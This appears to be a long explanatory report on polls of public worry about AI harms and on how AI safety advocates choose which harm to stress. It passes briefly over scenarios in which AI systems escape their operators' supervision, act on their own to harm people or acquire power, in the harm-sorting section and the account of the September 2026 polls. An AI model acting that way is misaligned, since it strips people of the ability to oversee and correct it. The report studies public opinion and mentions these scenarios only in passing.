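# Which AI harms the public worries about most, and what safety advocates should say about them

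## The dispute, and how worry about AI is measured

Pollsters have asked people about many worries over artificial intelligence (AI), including fraud, lost jobs, biased decisions, harm to children, cyberattacks and human extinction, and the ranking of these worries varies from poll to poll. AI safety advocates, the researchers and campaigners who try to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, disagree about which of these worries to raise in public.

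Their practical question is which harm an advocate who fears catastrophe should mention first, given one minute of a voter's attention. Opening with extinction may lose the voter's attention, while opening with job loss may win a supporter for retraining schemes who never hears about the catastrophe the advocate fears. Until recently few advocates had to choose, because they seldom spoke to voters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a decade in which wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk (extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) seriously. By April 2026 safety groups were making social media videos for the general public.

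### How the dispute took shape

The argument dates from 2023. On 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed it. Its second paragraph asked two questions about propaganda and automated jobs and two about nonhuman minds and loss of control, harms that people would soon set against each other. Nine days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from exploited workers, data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power. Their own 2021 critique of language models was the first reference listed in the letter. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's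 *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, also mentioned immediate risks such as misinformation in the release, but the sentence itself named only one harm from AI. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, also from May, two researchers objected that a focus on "long-term imagined risks" wronged the people whom AI was already hurting. In August, Brauner and Chan (2023) told readers of *Time* in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that they could worry about both present harms and future ones.

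This has led to four positions. Gebru and colleagues hold that present-day harms deserve priority in their own right. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, fear catastrophe but would lead with everyday harms, such as lost jobs and danger to children, to build public demand for rules that also reduce the larger risk. Others, including the campaign group ControlAI, would state the extinction risk plainly, arguing that voters cannot support strong measures against a danger nobody has described to them. A fourth group would avoid building a mass campaign on any AI harm because they fear that an aroused public would demand the wrong rules or make the issue partisan.

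### Sorting the harms

All four positions rely on a distinction between "present" and "future" harms, which is weaker than it sounds. Harms also differ in scale and cause, and the causes fall roughly into four kinds. Misuse is when a person directs an AI system to do damage. An accident is when a system fails without anyone intending it. Loss of control is when AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. Side effects of the business come from building and selling AI, even when the product works as intended. For instance, the Oxford Internet Institute gives an estimate of 360,000 gallons of cooling water a day for a medium-sized data centre.

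| Harm | Time | Scale | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams using cloned voices | Now | One victim at a time, many victims | Misuse |
| Biased hiring decisions | Now | One applicant at a time | Accident, or careless business |
| Job loss | Some now, perhaps far more later | From one worker to a whole economy | Side effect of the business |
| Cyberattacks | Now, perhaps worse later | From one bank account to a national power grid | Misuse or loss of control |
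| A pandemic engineered with AI's help | Later | Mass death | Misuse |
| AI systems that nobody can stop | Mostly later | Up to extinction | Loss of control |

Present-day harm means damage that AI is already doing or is clearly about to do. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, and extinction risk is the part of that risk in which no humans survive. Someone can fear catastrophe but dismiss extinction, so survey questions about "extinction" and "losing control" may get different answers.

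Job loss doesn't fit neatly into either category. A translator who has lost half her clients has suffered a present-day harm. But the Future of Life Institute's letter asked whether to automate away *all* the jobs, and an economy that no longer needs most people's work would affect who holds power as well as who earns a wage. A pollster can't tell which of the two a respondent who ticks "job loss" has in mind. Cyberattacks are also hard to classify, because a criminal can use a model to break into a hospital's computers, and an AI system could use the same skill to escape its operators' supervision. The act looks similar in both cases, but the cause is different, and the remedy probably is too.

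When people distinguish present harms from future ones, they are often distinguishing harms with settled evidence from harms whose evidence is disputed. Both sides agree that scams happen, but they dispute whether loss of control will. Gebru and colleagues count the concentration of power among ongoing harms, but that worry is also about the future, and many people who fear catastrophe share it.

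### Concern, salience and mobilisation

"What do people worry about most?" can mean at least three things. Concern is how worried people say they are when a survey asks about a named harm. Salience is how high an issue ranks among everything people think important, especially when they aren't given a list to choose from. Mobilisation is political action, such as signing petitions, writing letters, voting, donating or protesting. The example used here is an invented town of 1,000 adults, where a company proposes to build a data centre on its edge.

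| Harm | Very worried when asked | Name it unprompted as the country's biggest problem | Take some action within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams using cloned voices | 700 | 10 | 5 |
| Job loss to AI | 500 | 60 | 30 |
| The planned data centre | 250 | 2 | 150 |

The harms rank differently in each column. Scams frighten nearly everyone, but few people think of them as a national problem and even fewer know whom to write to. Voters connect job loss with the economy, which is already on their minds. Only a quarter of the town worries about the data centre, but there is a planning hearing on a known date and the council can reject the plan. An advocate who looked only at the first column would pick scams, the harm that the fewest people act on.

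Most of what researchers know concerns the first column. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of 189 public opinion surveys from 2014 to 2023 and found that 88% of the questions asked what people know or believe about AI. Only 7% asked about behaviour, and 4% about feelings. This gap matters because concern and willingness to act can differ. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a technology founder's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to job loss, which often comes near the top when surveys measure concern but scored a middling 58 out of 100 for willingness to act in a British trial.

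Salience is also hard to measure. Pollsters usually ask for the "most important problem" facing the country, and Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that this question combines an issue's importance, or how much weight a person gives it, with its problem status, or how far things are from what that person wants. On this account, the most important problem is the issue with the largest product of the two. Suppose a voter gives control of AI an importance of 9 but a problem status of 1, because nothing has yet gone badly wrong, and gives rent an importance of 5 and a problem status of 6. The products are 9 and 30, so the voter answers "rent" despite caring more about AI. AI could also rise in the rankings without anyone's view of it changing, because inflation fell. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, added that some respondents name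 the issue that matters most to them, while others name the one they think is at the top of the national agenda.

This is directly relevant to worry about catastrophic risk, which is mostly about things that have not happened yet. The closest experiment is about climate. In September 2009, Yeager, Larson and colleagues randomly assigned 906 American adults to four versions of the question, which respondents answered in their own words (*Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, 2011).

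| Problem to name | Global warming or the environment | Economy or unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important facing the country today | 1% | 49% |
| Most important facing the world today | 7% | 32% |
| Most important facing the world in the future | 14% | 21% |
| Most serious facing the world in the future "if nothing is done to stop it" | 25% | 10% |

A telephone survey that November gave much the same result: 2% named the environment in response to the first version and 21% in response to the last. In the same survey, 76% wanted the federal government to put "a lot" or "a great deal" of effort into such future problems. So a low rank on the traditional question is weak evidence that people want nothing done about a distant threat. It may still be a fair guide to what they will be thinking about on election day, which probably also matters to a campaigner with one minute.

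### How the question changes the ranking

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", and 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). Five months earlier, The Philadelphia Inquirer had reported research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety, in which the public ranked existential risk lowest among its possible concerns. Opinion may have changed in between, but the two results would be compatible even if the same people had answered both questions at the same time, because people rated a single concern in the first and ranked several in the second.

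When respondents rate each harm separately, they can say they are very concerned about every one, and some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them. Ratings therefore run high and differ little between harms. Choosing a top three forces people to leave harms out, so a harm that everyone ranks fourth doesn't appear in the results.

Asking people to answer in their own words also removes the prompt that a list provides. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that after the 2008 presidential election, 58% of voters who chose from a list of five issues said the economy had mattered most to them, compared with 35% of those who answered without a list. Of those who answered without a list, 43% gave an answer that was not on it. An open question measures what people already have in mind, so it will tend to miss any danger they have seldom heard about, even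 if they would find it very alarming on a list.

A choice between two items depends heavily on how the pollster describes the alternative. In January 2002 Pew asked half a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. For the other half, Pew replaced foreign policy with "the war on terrorism", which 52% chose, while 33% chose domestic policy. Job loss might likewise beat "risks from advanced AI" but lose to "terrorists using AI to make a virus", without anyone changing their mind.

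A small made-up case shows how far format alone can go. Ten people rate three harms from 1 (not worried) to 5 (extremely worried).

| Respondents | Scams | Job loss | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Three people | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Three people | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Three pollsters now visit them with different questionnaires.

| Question | Scams | Job loss | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
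| How many rate the harm 4 or 5? | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| How many put it among their two biggest worries? | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| How many call it their single biggest worry? | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Scams are the top worry in polls that asked people to rate harms or choose two, while extinction is the top worry in the one poll that asked for a single choice. In head-to-head questions, people choose scams over extinction by six to four, and job loss over extinction by the same margin. The rankings differ because a minority worries intensely about extinction and everyone else hardly worries about it, whereas many people worry about scams but few fear them most.

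Real publics do not always divide so neatly, and changing the question format often leaves the ranking unchanged. Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, compared ratings with rankings of personal values in a 1980 American survey and found that the two methods put the values in a similar overall order. Lau and Kennedy (2019), in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, ran a randomised test on 4,581 American adults, who either ticked misfortunes on a list, such as losing a job or paying too much for a repair, or answered yes or no to each one. Asking about each item separately raised the figures by 8 percentage points on average but barely changed the ranking. In an earlier test with vaguer items, the ranking did change. When people considered the statement "honor and duty are my core values" by itself, 78% agreed, which placed it second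 among the traits on offer, but only 44% ticked it on a list, which placed it fourth. Worry about AI is surely closer to a vague attitude than to a memory of paying too much for a repair, so rankings of AI harms are probably among the less stable ones.

Surveys show the broad direction of public opinion on AI more reliably than they show how specific worries rank. Roser compared five American surveys, all with randomly recruited samples, that worded the general question about AI differently. When Pew offered a middle answer in June 2026, 37% chose it and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Yet under every wording, more people leaned negative than positive.

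## What people say they worry about most

Between June 2025 and February 2026, pollsters ran at least five surveys that compared AI harms, and a different harm came first in each. Job loss came first in the largest survey, run by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the polling firm YouGov (Anthropic, 2026). Misinformation came first in Travis M.'s *Study Report* for Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decisions. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) asked Americans who saw high risks in AI to explain why in their own words, and they most often mentioned the erosion of human skills and connections. Fraud came first in a poll by the research firm JL Partners, which the news article *America's AI Fears Exposed* (2026) describes. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in the Seismic Foundation's survey of five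 countries, slightly more people worried about AI's effect on relationships than about its effect on jobs.

| Survey | Sample | Fieldwork | What respondents did | Highest results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | 1 November to 11 December 2025 | Flagged any number of 20 harms, then rated their worry about each | Job loss 64%, cognitive dependency 56%, misinformation 52% |
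| Travis M. | 403 Americans | October 2025 | Rated each of 16 concerns from 0 to 4 | Misinformation, then scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control |
| Pew Research Center | 5,023 American adults, of whom the 57% who rated AI's risks as high explained why | 9 to 15 June 2025 | Gave their main reason in their own words | Erosion of human skills and connections 27%, harm to accurate information 18%, weak control over AI 17% |
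| *America's AI Fears Exposed* | Over 3,000 Americans | December 2025 to February 2026 | Chose their top three concerns | Fraud 37%, inaccurate answers 32%, surveillance 28% |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | About 2,000 people in each of the US, UK, France, Germany and Poland | June 2025 | Expressed concern about as many effects as they liked | Relationships 60%, jobs 57% |

These surveys don't measure public opinion equally well. Anthropic's margin of error of 0.6 percentage points covers only sampling error, not any bias from which harms the company listed or how it worded them. Travis M. used an online recruitment platform and surveyed 403 people, too few to distinguish between harms with similar scores. *America's AI Fears Exposed* gives some of the JL Partners results without the full list of options. All five surveys were done before September 2026, when opinion about AI changed sharply.

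### Why the winner changes

A harm can't rank first in a survey that doesn't list it. None of Travis M.'s sixteen concerns matches Anthropic's runner-up, cognitive dependency, which means relying on AI until one can no longer think for oneself. Travis M. also acknowledges leaving out data centres, AI's use of energy and water, and children's access to inappropriate content, which became more prominent while the study was under way. Job loss came third in a Politico poll that did offer electricity as an answer. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reported in February that 29% of respondents were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job loss. The same poll asked about building data centres nearby, which may have made people think of power bills.

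Chapman University in California runs a yearly survey of what Americans fear, which shows the same effect over a longer list. In *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), 49.2% were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce. In the next survey, from spring 2026, that fear was somewhere in the top 25, but two other AI fears that a question only about jobs would have missed ranked far above it. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI "harming the political process" came third among all fears and AI "hurting the economy" came seventh.

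Corrupt government officials ranked first among all fears, as they do every year. Many people who fear what AI will do to politics probably distrusted politics already and extended that distrust to AI when asked about it. Anthropic makes a similar point about the top harms on its own list, noting that before AI, automation was already taking jobs, smartphones were making people dependent, and social media was spreading falsehoods. A catastrophe caused by AI has no such precedent, which puts it at a disadvantage on any list.

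*America's AI Fears Exposed*, the article on the fraud poll, gives the share of respondents who put each of seven concerns in their top three. Those shares add up to 177%. If every respondent used all three choices, the total should be 300%, so about 123 points went to concerns without a published top-three share. None of those can have exceeded fraud's 37%, so there must have been at least four of them. Children's safety was one, since 14% of respondents called it their number one concern. Job loss may have been another, in which case it ranked below fraud. But if JL Partners left job loss off the list, respondents couldn't have chosen it over fraud.

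The ranking also depends on how finely pollsters divide a worry. Pew put answers about laziness, creativity, critical thinking and human connection into one category, which came first with 27%. Had Pew counted skills and connections separately, and had the answers split about evenly, each would have scored around 13% or 14%, and accurate information would have come first with 18%. Politico's poll did the opposite, listing higher bills and blackouts separately although both are worries about the power supply. Together they took 53% of the answers, two and a half times the share for jobs. Dividing a worry matters much less when people rate each item separately, because a high rating for one item doesn't lower the rating for another.

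Wording probably explains the strangest disagreement, which is over relationships. They ranked ahead of jobs in the Seismic survey but fifteenth out of sixteen in Travis M.'s study four months later. Seismic's result concerned AI *replacing* human relationships, which sounds like something that could happen to everyone. Travis M. asked about bonds that people form with AI companions, and half the participants read a longer description of users grieving for chatbots that an update had changed. Many of those readers probably saw this as a problem for other people. The two results are also closer than the ranks suggest, since the average participant in Travis M.'s study was at least "somewhat concerned" about every item except the lowest-ranked, suffering by AI systems themselves.

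Travis M.'s data also suggest why ratings differ so little from harm to harm. The correlation between one concern and another averaged 0.48, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 a perfect one, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation. People who worry about scams therefore tend to worry about armed drones and plagiarism too, and much of each rating reflects a general unease about AI. The first three concerns were rated clearly higher than the last twelve, but the order within those twelve is uncertain. Travis M. also randomly gave half the participants a fuller description of each harm, with examples. Their average worry was only 0.14 points higher on the five-point scale, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

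The number of choices people are given changes the percentages even when the ranking stays the same. Anthropic let people flag as many harms as they liked and counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried". Even so, only three of the twenty harms worried a majority, though each worried at least a quarter. JL Partners allowed three choices, so its top harm, fraud, needed only 37%. Pew's figure for the loss of human skills is 27% of the people who rated AI's risks as high, or about 15% of all adults. These figures therefore don't show that Americans fear job loss (64%) more than fraud, or fraud more than the loss of human skills.

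### Worry for society and worry for oneself

Americans are more worried about what AI will do to society than about what it will do to them. Before Travis M. showed participants any specific harms, 55% chose one of the two highest levels of concern for society, and 35% did so for their own lives. 43% of participants were more concerned for society than for themselves, and only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves.

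Pollsters have asked about job loss in many ways, and the differences can matter a lot. Gallup (2026) asked about the number of jobs in the country. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works for Democrats, asked about young people in general and about the respondent's family. Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,446 adults about the whole workforce in August 2025 (Davis, 2025), then asked about the respondent's own household in June 2026 (Konduparty, 2026). A Quinnipiac poll asked the same sample about jobs nationally and about their own. Quinnipiac University's release of 30 March, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), emphasised the expected national losses, while eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good* also highlighted how workers felt about their own jobs.

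| What people were asked about | Share who agreed or were concerned | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs in the US over the next ten years | 79% | Gallup, 2026 |
| Fewer openings for young people entering work | 79% | Blue Rose Research, 2026 |
| Too many people permanently out of work | 71% | Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 |
| Fewer job opportunities for people | 70% | Quinnipiac University, March 2026 |
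| Someone in the family losing a job to AI within a year | 56% | Blue Rose Research, 2026 |
| Someone in the household losing work to AI | 53% | Reuters/Ipsos, June 2026 |
| The respondent's own job (employed people only) | 30% | eWeek, on the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll |

Anthropic's 64% falls between the national and the household questions. The survey asked people which harms *personally* concerned them, but many respondents were evidently concerned about other people's jobs. Advocates shouldn't assume that the two-thirds of Americans who worry about AI taking jobs all fear losing their own.

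In the Blue Rose poll, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year at all. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, since the second question also covers jobs lost to AI. The gap is small and may be chance. Naming AI as the cause may also make losing a job easier to imagine, in which case polls that name AI in every item will overstate how much AI adds to worries people already have.

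Fraud is the main exception to this pattern. *America's AI Fears Exposed* describes the top concern as falling for an AI-enabled fraud, which would harm the respondent personally. Anyone with a telephone can get a call in a cloned voice, whereas a plumber or a pensioner may feel fairly safe from losing a job to software. The article also cites an FBI estimate of nearly $900 million lost to AI-related crime in a year, so the fear has some basis.

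### Worries that stay near the top

Four of the surveys included enough harms for a comparison of ranks. The Seismic figures cover too few to include.

| Harm | Anthropic | Travis M. | Pew Research Center | *America's AI Fears Exposed* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or inaccurate information | 3rd | 1st | 2nd | 2nd |
| Fraud, crime and other misuse | Among the most common | 2nd | 4th | 1st |
| Surveillance and authoritarian control | Among the most common | 3rd | Not among the four main reasons | 3rd |
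| Job loss | 1st | 4th | Not among the four main reasons | No figure |
| AI beyond human control | Below crime, surveillance and terrorism | 7th and 13th, in two versions | 3rd | No figure |

False information is the only harm that ranks in the top three everywhere, and other polls show similar concern. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 77% worried that people would use AI to stir up political chaos, compared with 71% who worried about jobs. *Most Americans Fear AI* links the worry about political chaos to the spread of realistic fake videos. In a 2025 poll of Californians that Futurism described, deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video) came first with 64%, followed by disinformation with 59%. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which surveyed more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025, found that people asked to explain in their own words why AI was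 unsafe mainly mentioned inaccurate information, malicious use and too little control.

Part of this consistency comes from how much "misinformation" covers. The JL Partners question was about chatbots giving wrong answers. Travis M.'s was about propaganda, deepfakes and swarms of bots, and Pew's respondents often complained that they could no longer tell what was real. Someone worried about political deepfakes and someone worried about bad medical advice from a chatbot might both tick "misinformation", but a law against political deepfakes would do nothing for the second person.

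Fraud and misuse also rank high in every question format, as does surveillance whenever it appears on a list. Job loss ranks in the top four whenever pollsters list it, but people seem to mention it less readily when answering in their own words. Pew's question may be partly responsible, because it asked about risks "for society" and invited people to explain their answers, which favours worries that people can support with an argument. One woman Pew quotes, for example, wrote a short argument about hardship and how character forms.

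Fear of losing control over AI varies the most between studies. It was the third most common reason in Pew's open-ended answers, but Travis M.'s participants ranked "ceding of more and more control to AIs" seventh and superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every domain, thirteenth. Anthropic found that Americans mentioned AI "going rogue" less often than crime, surveillance or terrorism. The news digest TokenFeed reports that rogue AI came last of the twenty harms, at 27%. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give that number, though it is consistent with the statement that every harm worried at least a quarter of people. But across several polls reviewed by Trippenbach and colleagues, including the Seismic survey, about 60% of people said they were concerned about loss-of-control scenarios, about the same as for relationships and jobs.

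By autumn 2026, keeping AI under human control ranked at the top in at least one national poll. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported on 8 October that about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to do this. About as many said the same of protecting workers. Smaller majorities said it of limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, and slightly under half said it of competing with China. Three weeks earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

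Opinion had moved in between, but the questions had also changed. Hardly anyone would reject the goal of "keeping AI under human control", and people can support it while thinking of slow regulators, careless companies or a chatbot that refuses to hand over to a human. Pew, for example, counted one man's complaint that society would be too slow to regulate as a worry about control. The broad wording therefore probably picks up several kinds of worry, of which fear of a takeover is only one. Agreeing with a question about "going rogue" or "superintelligence" means accepting a particular story about what AI will do. We can't tell from the polls how much of the rise came from the wording and how much from events.

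### Who worries about which harm

Answers mostly vary less between groups than between questions. Travis M. tested twelve personal traits, including age, income, education, religion and politics, which together explained only 8% of the variation in overall concern. Anthropic found that job loss was the top worry in every state, ranging from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa, and among supporters of both main parties. Still, some groups differ in what they worry about, which matters to campaigners choosing an audience.

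Women tend to worry about AI more than men do. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found this across 25 countries in spring 2025, and men were more positive than women in every country in a nine-country survey described by Social Europe. The size of the gap is less clear. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the press release for the five-country survey, reports that women are "2.2 times more concerned about AI than men" but doesn't name the question behind that ratio. Travis M. found that women were slightly more worried about autonomous weapons and about AI widening inequality, but found no notable difference for most other harms, including job loss and scams. The Reuters/Ipsos poll of June 2026 also found men and women about equally worried that someone in their household would lose a job to AI.

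Age differences in concern about AI have been changing. Older people were more concerned than younger ones in Pew's 2025 international survey. But in June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 55% of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the first majority in that age group and about the same share as among people over 65. Young people's worries seem to centre on work. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 81% of Gen Z (people born from the late 1990s onwards) expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 70% of all adults. In the Seismic survey, 60% of students feared they would struggle to find work in a world with AI. Gallup found that worry about jobs had risen most since 2025 among people near the start and near the end of their careers.

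Lower income and higher education have both been linked to more worry about AI taking jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues report that poorer respondents were more worried about AI in general and about jobs. They suggest that people who feel the system already works against them see AI as one more part of it. In Anthropic's survey, however, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried about job loss than those who had gone no further than high school. This difference is surprising because income and education usually rise together, though the surveys covered different countries. Anthropic attributes its finding to educated people doing the kind of work that AI companies are trying to automate. Poorer people may distrust AI more broadly, while graduates have a narrower and more recent fear about their own professions.

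In Anthropic's survey, 59% of households with children were worried about job loss, against 66% of those without, although it was the most common fear in both groups. Trippenbach and colleagues found that 52% of parents in the five countries would worry if their child became friends with an AI, and 69% if the child began a romantic relationship with one (the press release gives 67%). Seismic asked this in June 2025, before reports of a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot had made the subject familiar.

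Americans over 65 are more alarmed about AI's effect on children than Americans of the usual age for raising them. *America's AI Fears Exposed* reports that one in three people over 65 thought AI was having a "very negative" impact on children, compared with 14% of those aged 30 to 49. Another 14% of the younger group called its influence "very positive". Older people may see the dangers more clearly, or they may know less about how children use AI, and we can't tell which from the poll.

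People who use AI heavily are generally less afraid of it. Anthropic found that 54% of Americans who use it every day at work worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who never use it. For cognitive dependency, the figures were 46% and 62%. The heaviest users, the 6% or so who use it every day both at work and at home, were less worried than the general public about all twenty harms. Marketplace reports the same tendency in the Chapman survey.

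These surveys can't show that using AI makes people less worried about it. Heavy users are disproportionately young, male and keen on new technology, and they may have been relaxed about AI before they tried it. They also tend to have degrees, and in Anthropic's data people with degrees worry more about jobs, so the two patterns partly cancel out in the averages. The answers on dependency are another reason for caution, because the people most exposed to that harm were less likely to worry about it. About a fifth of those who worried about dependency said that losing access to AI tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who didn't.

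The difference may also be shrinking, or it may never have been large for worry in general. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found in August 2026 that 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans.

Seismic found a group in which heavy use and strong worry go together. It asked respondents to place themselves between fifteen pairs of opposed statements, then used statistical clustering to sort them by their answers into twenty segments. One segment, which Seismic calls the Tech-Positive Urbanites and estimates at 20.2 million people across the five countries, trusts AI more than most people do, even to manage money or mentor children. Its members are also very worried about AI's risks and more likely than average to protest. Comparing the average user with the average non-user would almost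 completely hide this group.

### Beyond the United States and western Europe

Most of the polls that rank harms are American, so their rankings may not hold elsewhere. The British research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that the most common fears included lost jobs, loss of human control over advanced AI and misuse by bad actors, and that many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control". People in rich countries were especially worried about AI replacing office workers and new recruits.

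Countries differed much more in their overall attitudes to AI. Americans and Canadians were the most likely to think that AI would make society worse on balance, while Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. GZERO links the optimism to hopes of economic growth and wider opportunity. Automation may also seem less threatening in countries where few people have office jobs to lose.

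People who are optimistic about AI can still see serious dangers in it, and India is the clearest case. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reported that only 19% of Indians in Pew's spring 2025 survey were more concerned than excited about AI, close to South Korea's 16% and far below the American figure of about half. Yet GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), based on a 2025 survey of 33 countries, found that 40% of Gen Z Indians considered the dangers of AI "very serious", the same share as among young Americans. The share was 39% in Indonesia and South Africa and 34% in Kenya, while young people in China were far less worried. Some of the difference between the two surveys must come from comparing young people with all adults. The questions also differ, since Pew asked people to weigh their concern against their excitement, and someone can think the dangers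 are very serious but the benefits are greater.

Brazil is harder to explain. About half of Brazilians told Pew they were more concerned than excited, making them among the most worried publics in the world, yet Public First found them among the most hopeful. Pew asked about AI in daily life and Public First about its effect on society, so Brazilians may expect AI to help the country but dislike it in their own lives, roughly the reverse of what Travis M. found among Americans. Neither Pew nor GlobeScan named a specific harm in its question, so a young Kenyan who calls the dangers of AI very serious could be thinking of fraud, trouble finding a first job, or machines that nobody can switch off.

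## How fear of extinction has changed, and how high AI ranks among other issues

The best measure of change comes from the polling firm YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned | Very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | 18% |
| 2024 | 39% | No figure |
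| March 2025 | 37% | No figure |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 43% | 16% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 45% | 18% |

The share of Americans who feared that AI would end humanity hardly changed in two and a half years of rapid progress in the technology. The two most recent surveys each had a margin of error of about 4 points, so 43% and 45% are practically the same. The first figure comes from YouGov (2023), the second from the British magazine New Humanist, the two for 2025 from YouGov (2025) and the last from YouGov (2026).

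The other responses changed more. The share who were not very or not at all concerned fell from 47% in November 2023 to 38% in April 2026, while the share who weren't sure rose from 11% to 18%. Some people may have stopped dismissing the idea without starting to worry about it. But the 2023 figures come from a one-day poll and the 2026 figures from a long survey in which people had already answered many other questions about AI, so the difference in format may explain some of the change.

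### Earlier signs that people took the risk seriously

Britain saw a larger change at the start of the period. According to New Humanist, YouGov found that the share of Britons who put AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in 2022 to 17% in 2023. YouGov's respondents chose from a list. For *British public perception of existential risks* (2024), Elsey and Moss of the research organisation Rethink Priorities instead asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause extinction within a century. In that survey, conducted between 31 July and 2 August 2024, only 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics and 25% for cosmic events such as asteroids.

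Nearly everyone in the Rethink Priorities survey gave three unprompted answers, whereas YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two, so the Rethink Priorities figures should have been higher. Its figure for climate change was higher, at 58% against YouGov's 38%, but its figure for AI was lower. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or that they do think of it but worry about looking silly. If they worry about looking silly, the public warnings of 2026 could have changed what people were willing to tell a pollster as well as what they believed.

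An earlier Rethink Priorities survey asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction before 2100. The median estimate was about 15%, although the most common answer was around 1%. Someone who answers 15% could reasonably tell one pollster that they are concerned about extinction and another that it is unlikely.

A figure attributed to the Seismic Foundation seems to contradict this stability. It shows concern about loss of control falling from 67% to 36% in two years, while other polls stayed near 60%. A real fall of 31 points would be surprising, because YouGov's extinction question never moved by more than 8 points between any two of the readings above. Different wording could easily produce a drop that large. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 80% were concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making" and 45% about the end of the human race, a gap of 35 points between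 two questions that are both, in some sense, about humans losing control. Unless the 67% and the 36% come from the same question, put to similar samples, they aren't good evidence that anyone became less worried.

### The polls of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest, warned on X that superhuman AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power. The next day, a local news site in northern California quoted the warning in a readers' poll, *POLL! Are You Worried That A.I. Might Kill Us All?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026), which misnamed Coxon as David. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes what followed. Coxon accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief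 executive, Dario Amodei, then published a long essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it. By 15 September, American public radio was reporting that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged over the past week (Brumfiel, 2026, *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*).

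Four national polls came out before the end of the month. The first was a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults. The Express Tribune reported its results in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) on 16 September, eight days after Coxon's post. CBS News followed on 18 September. The Economist and YouGov ran their poll from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov reported the results in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Quinnipiac published its poll on 30 September.

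| Poll | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, as Landymore reports it | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance, and 17% were "almost certain" |
| CBS News | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
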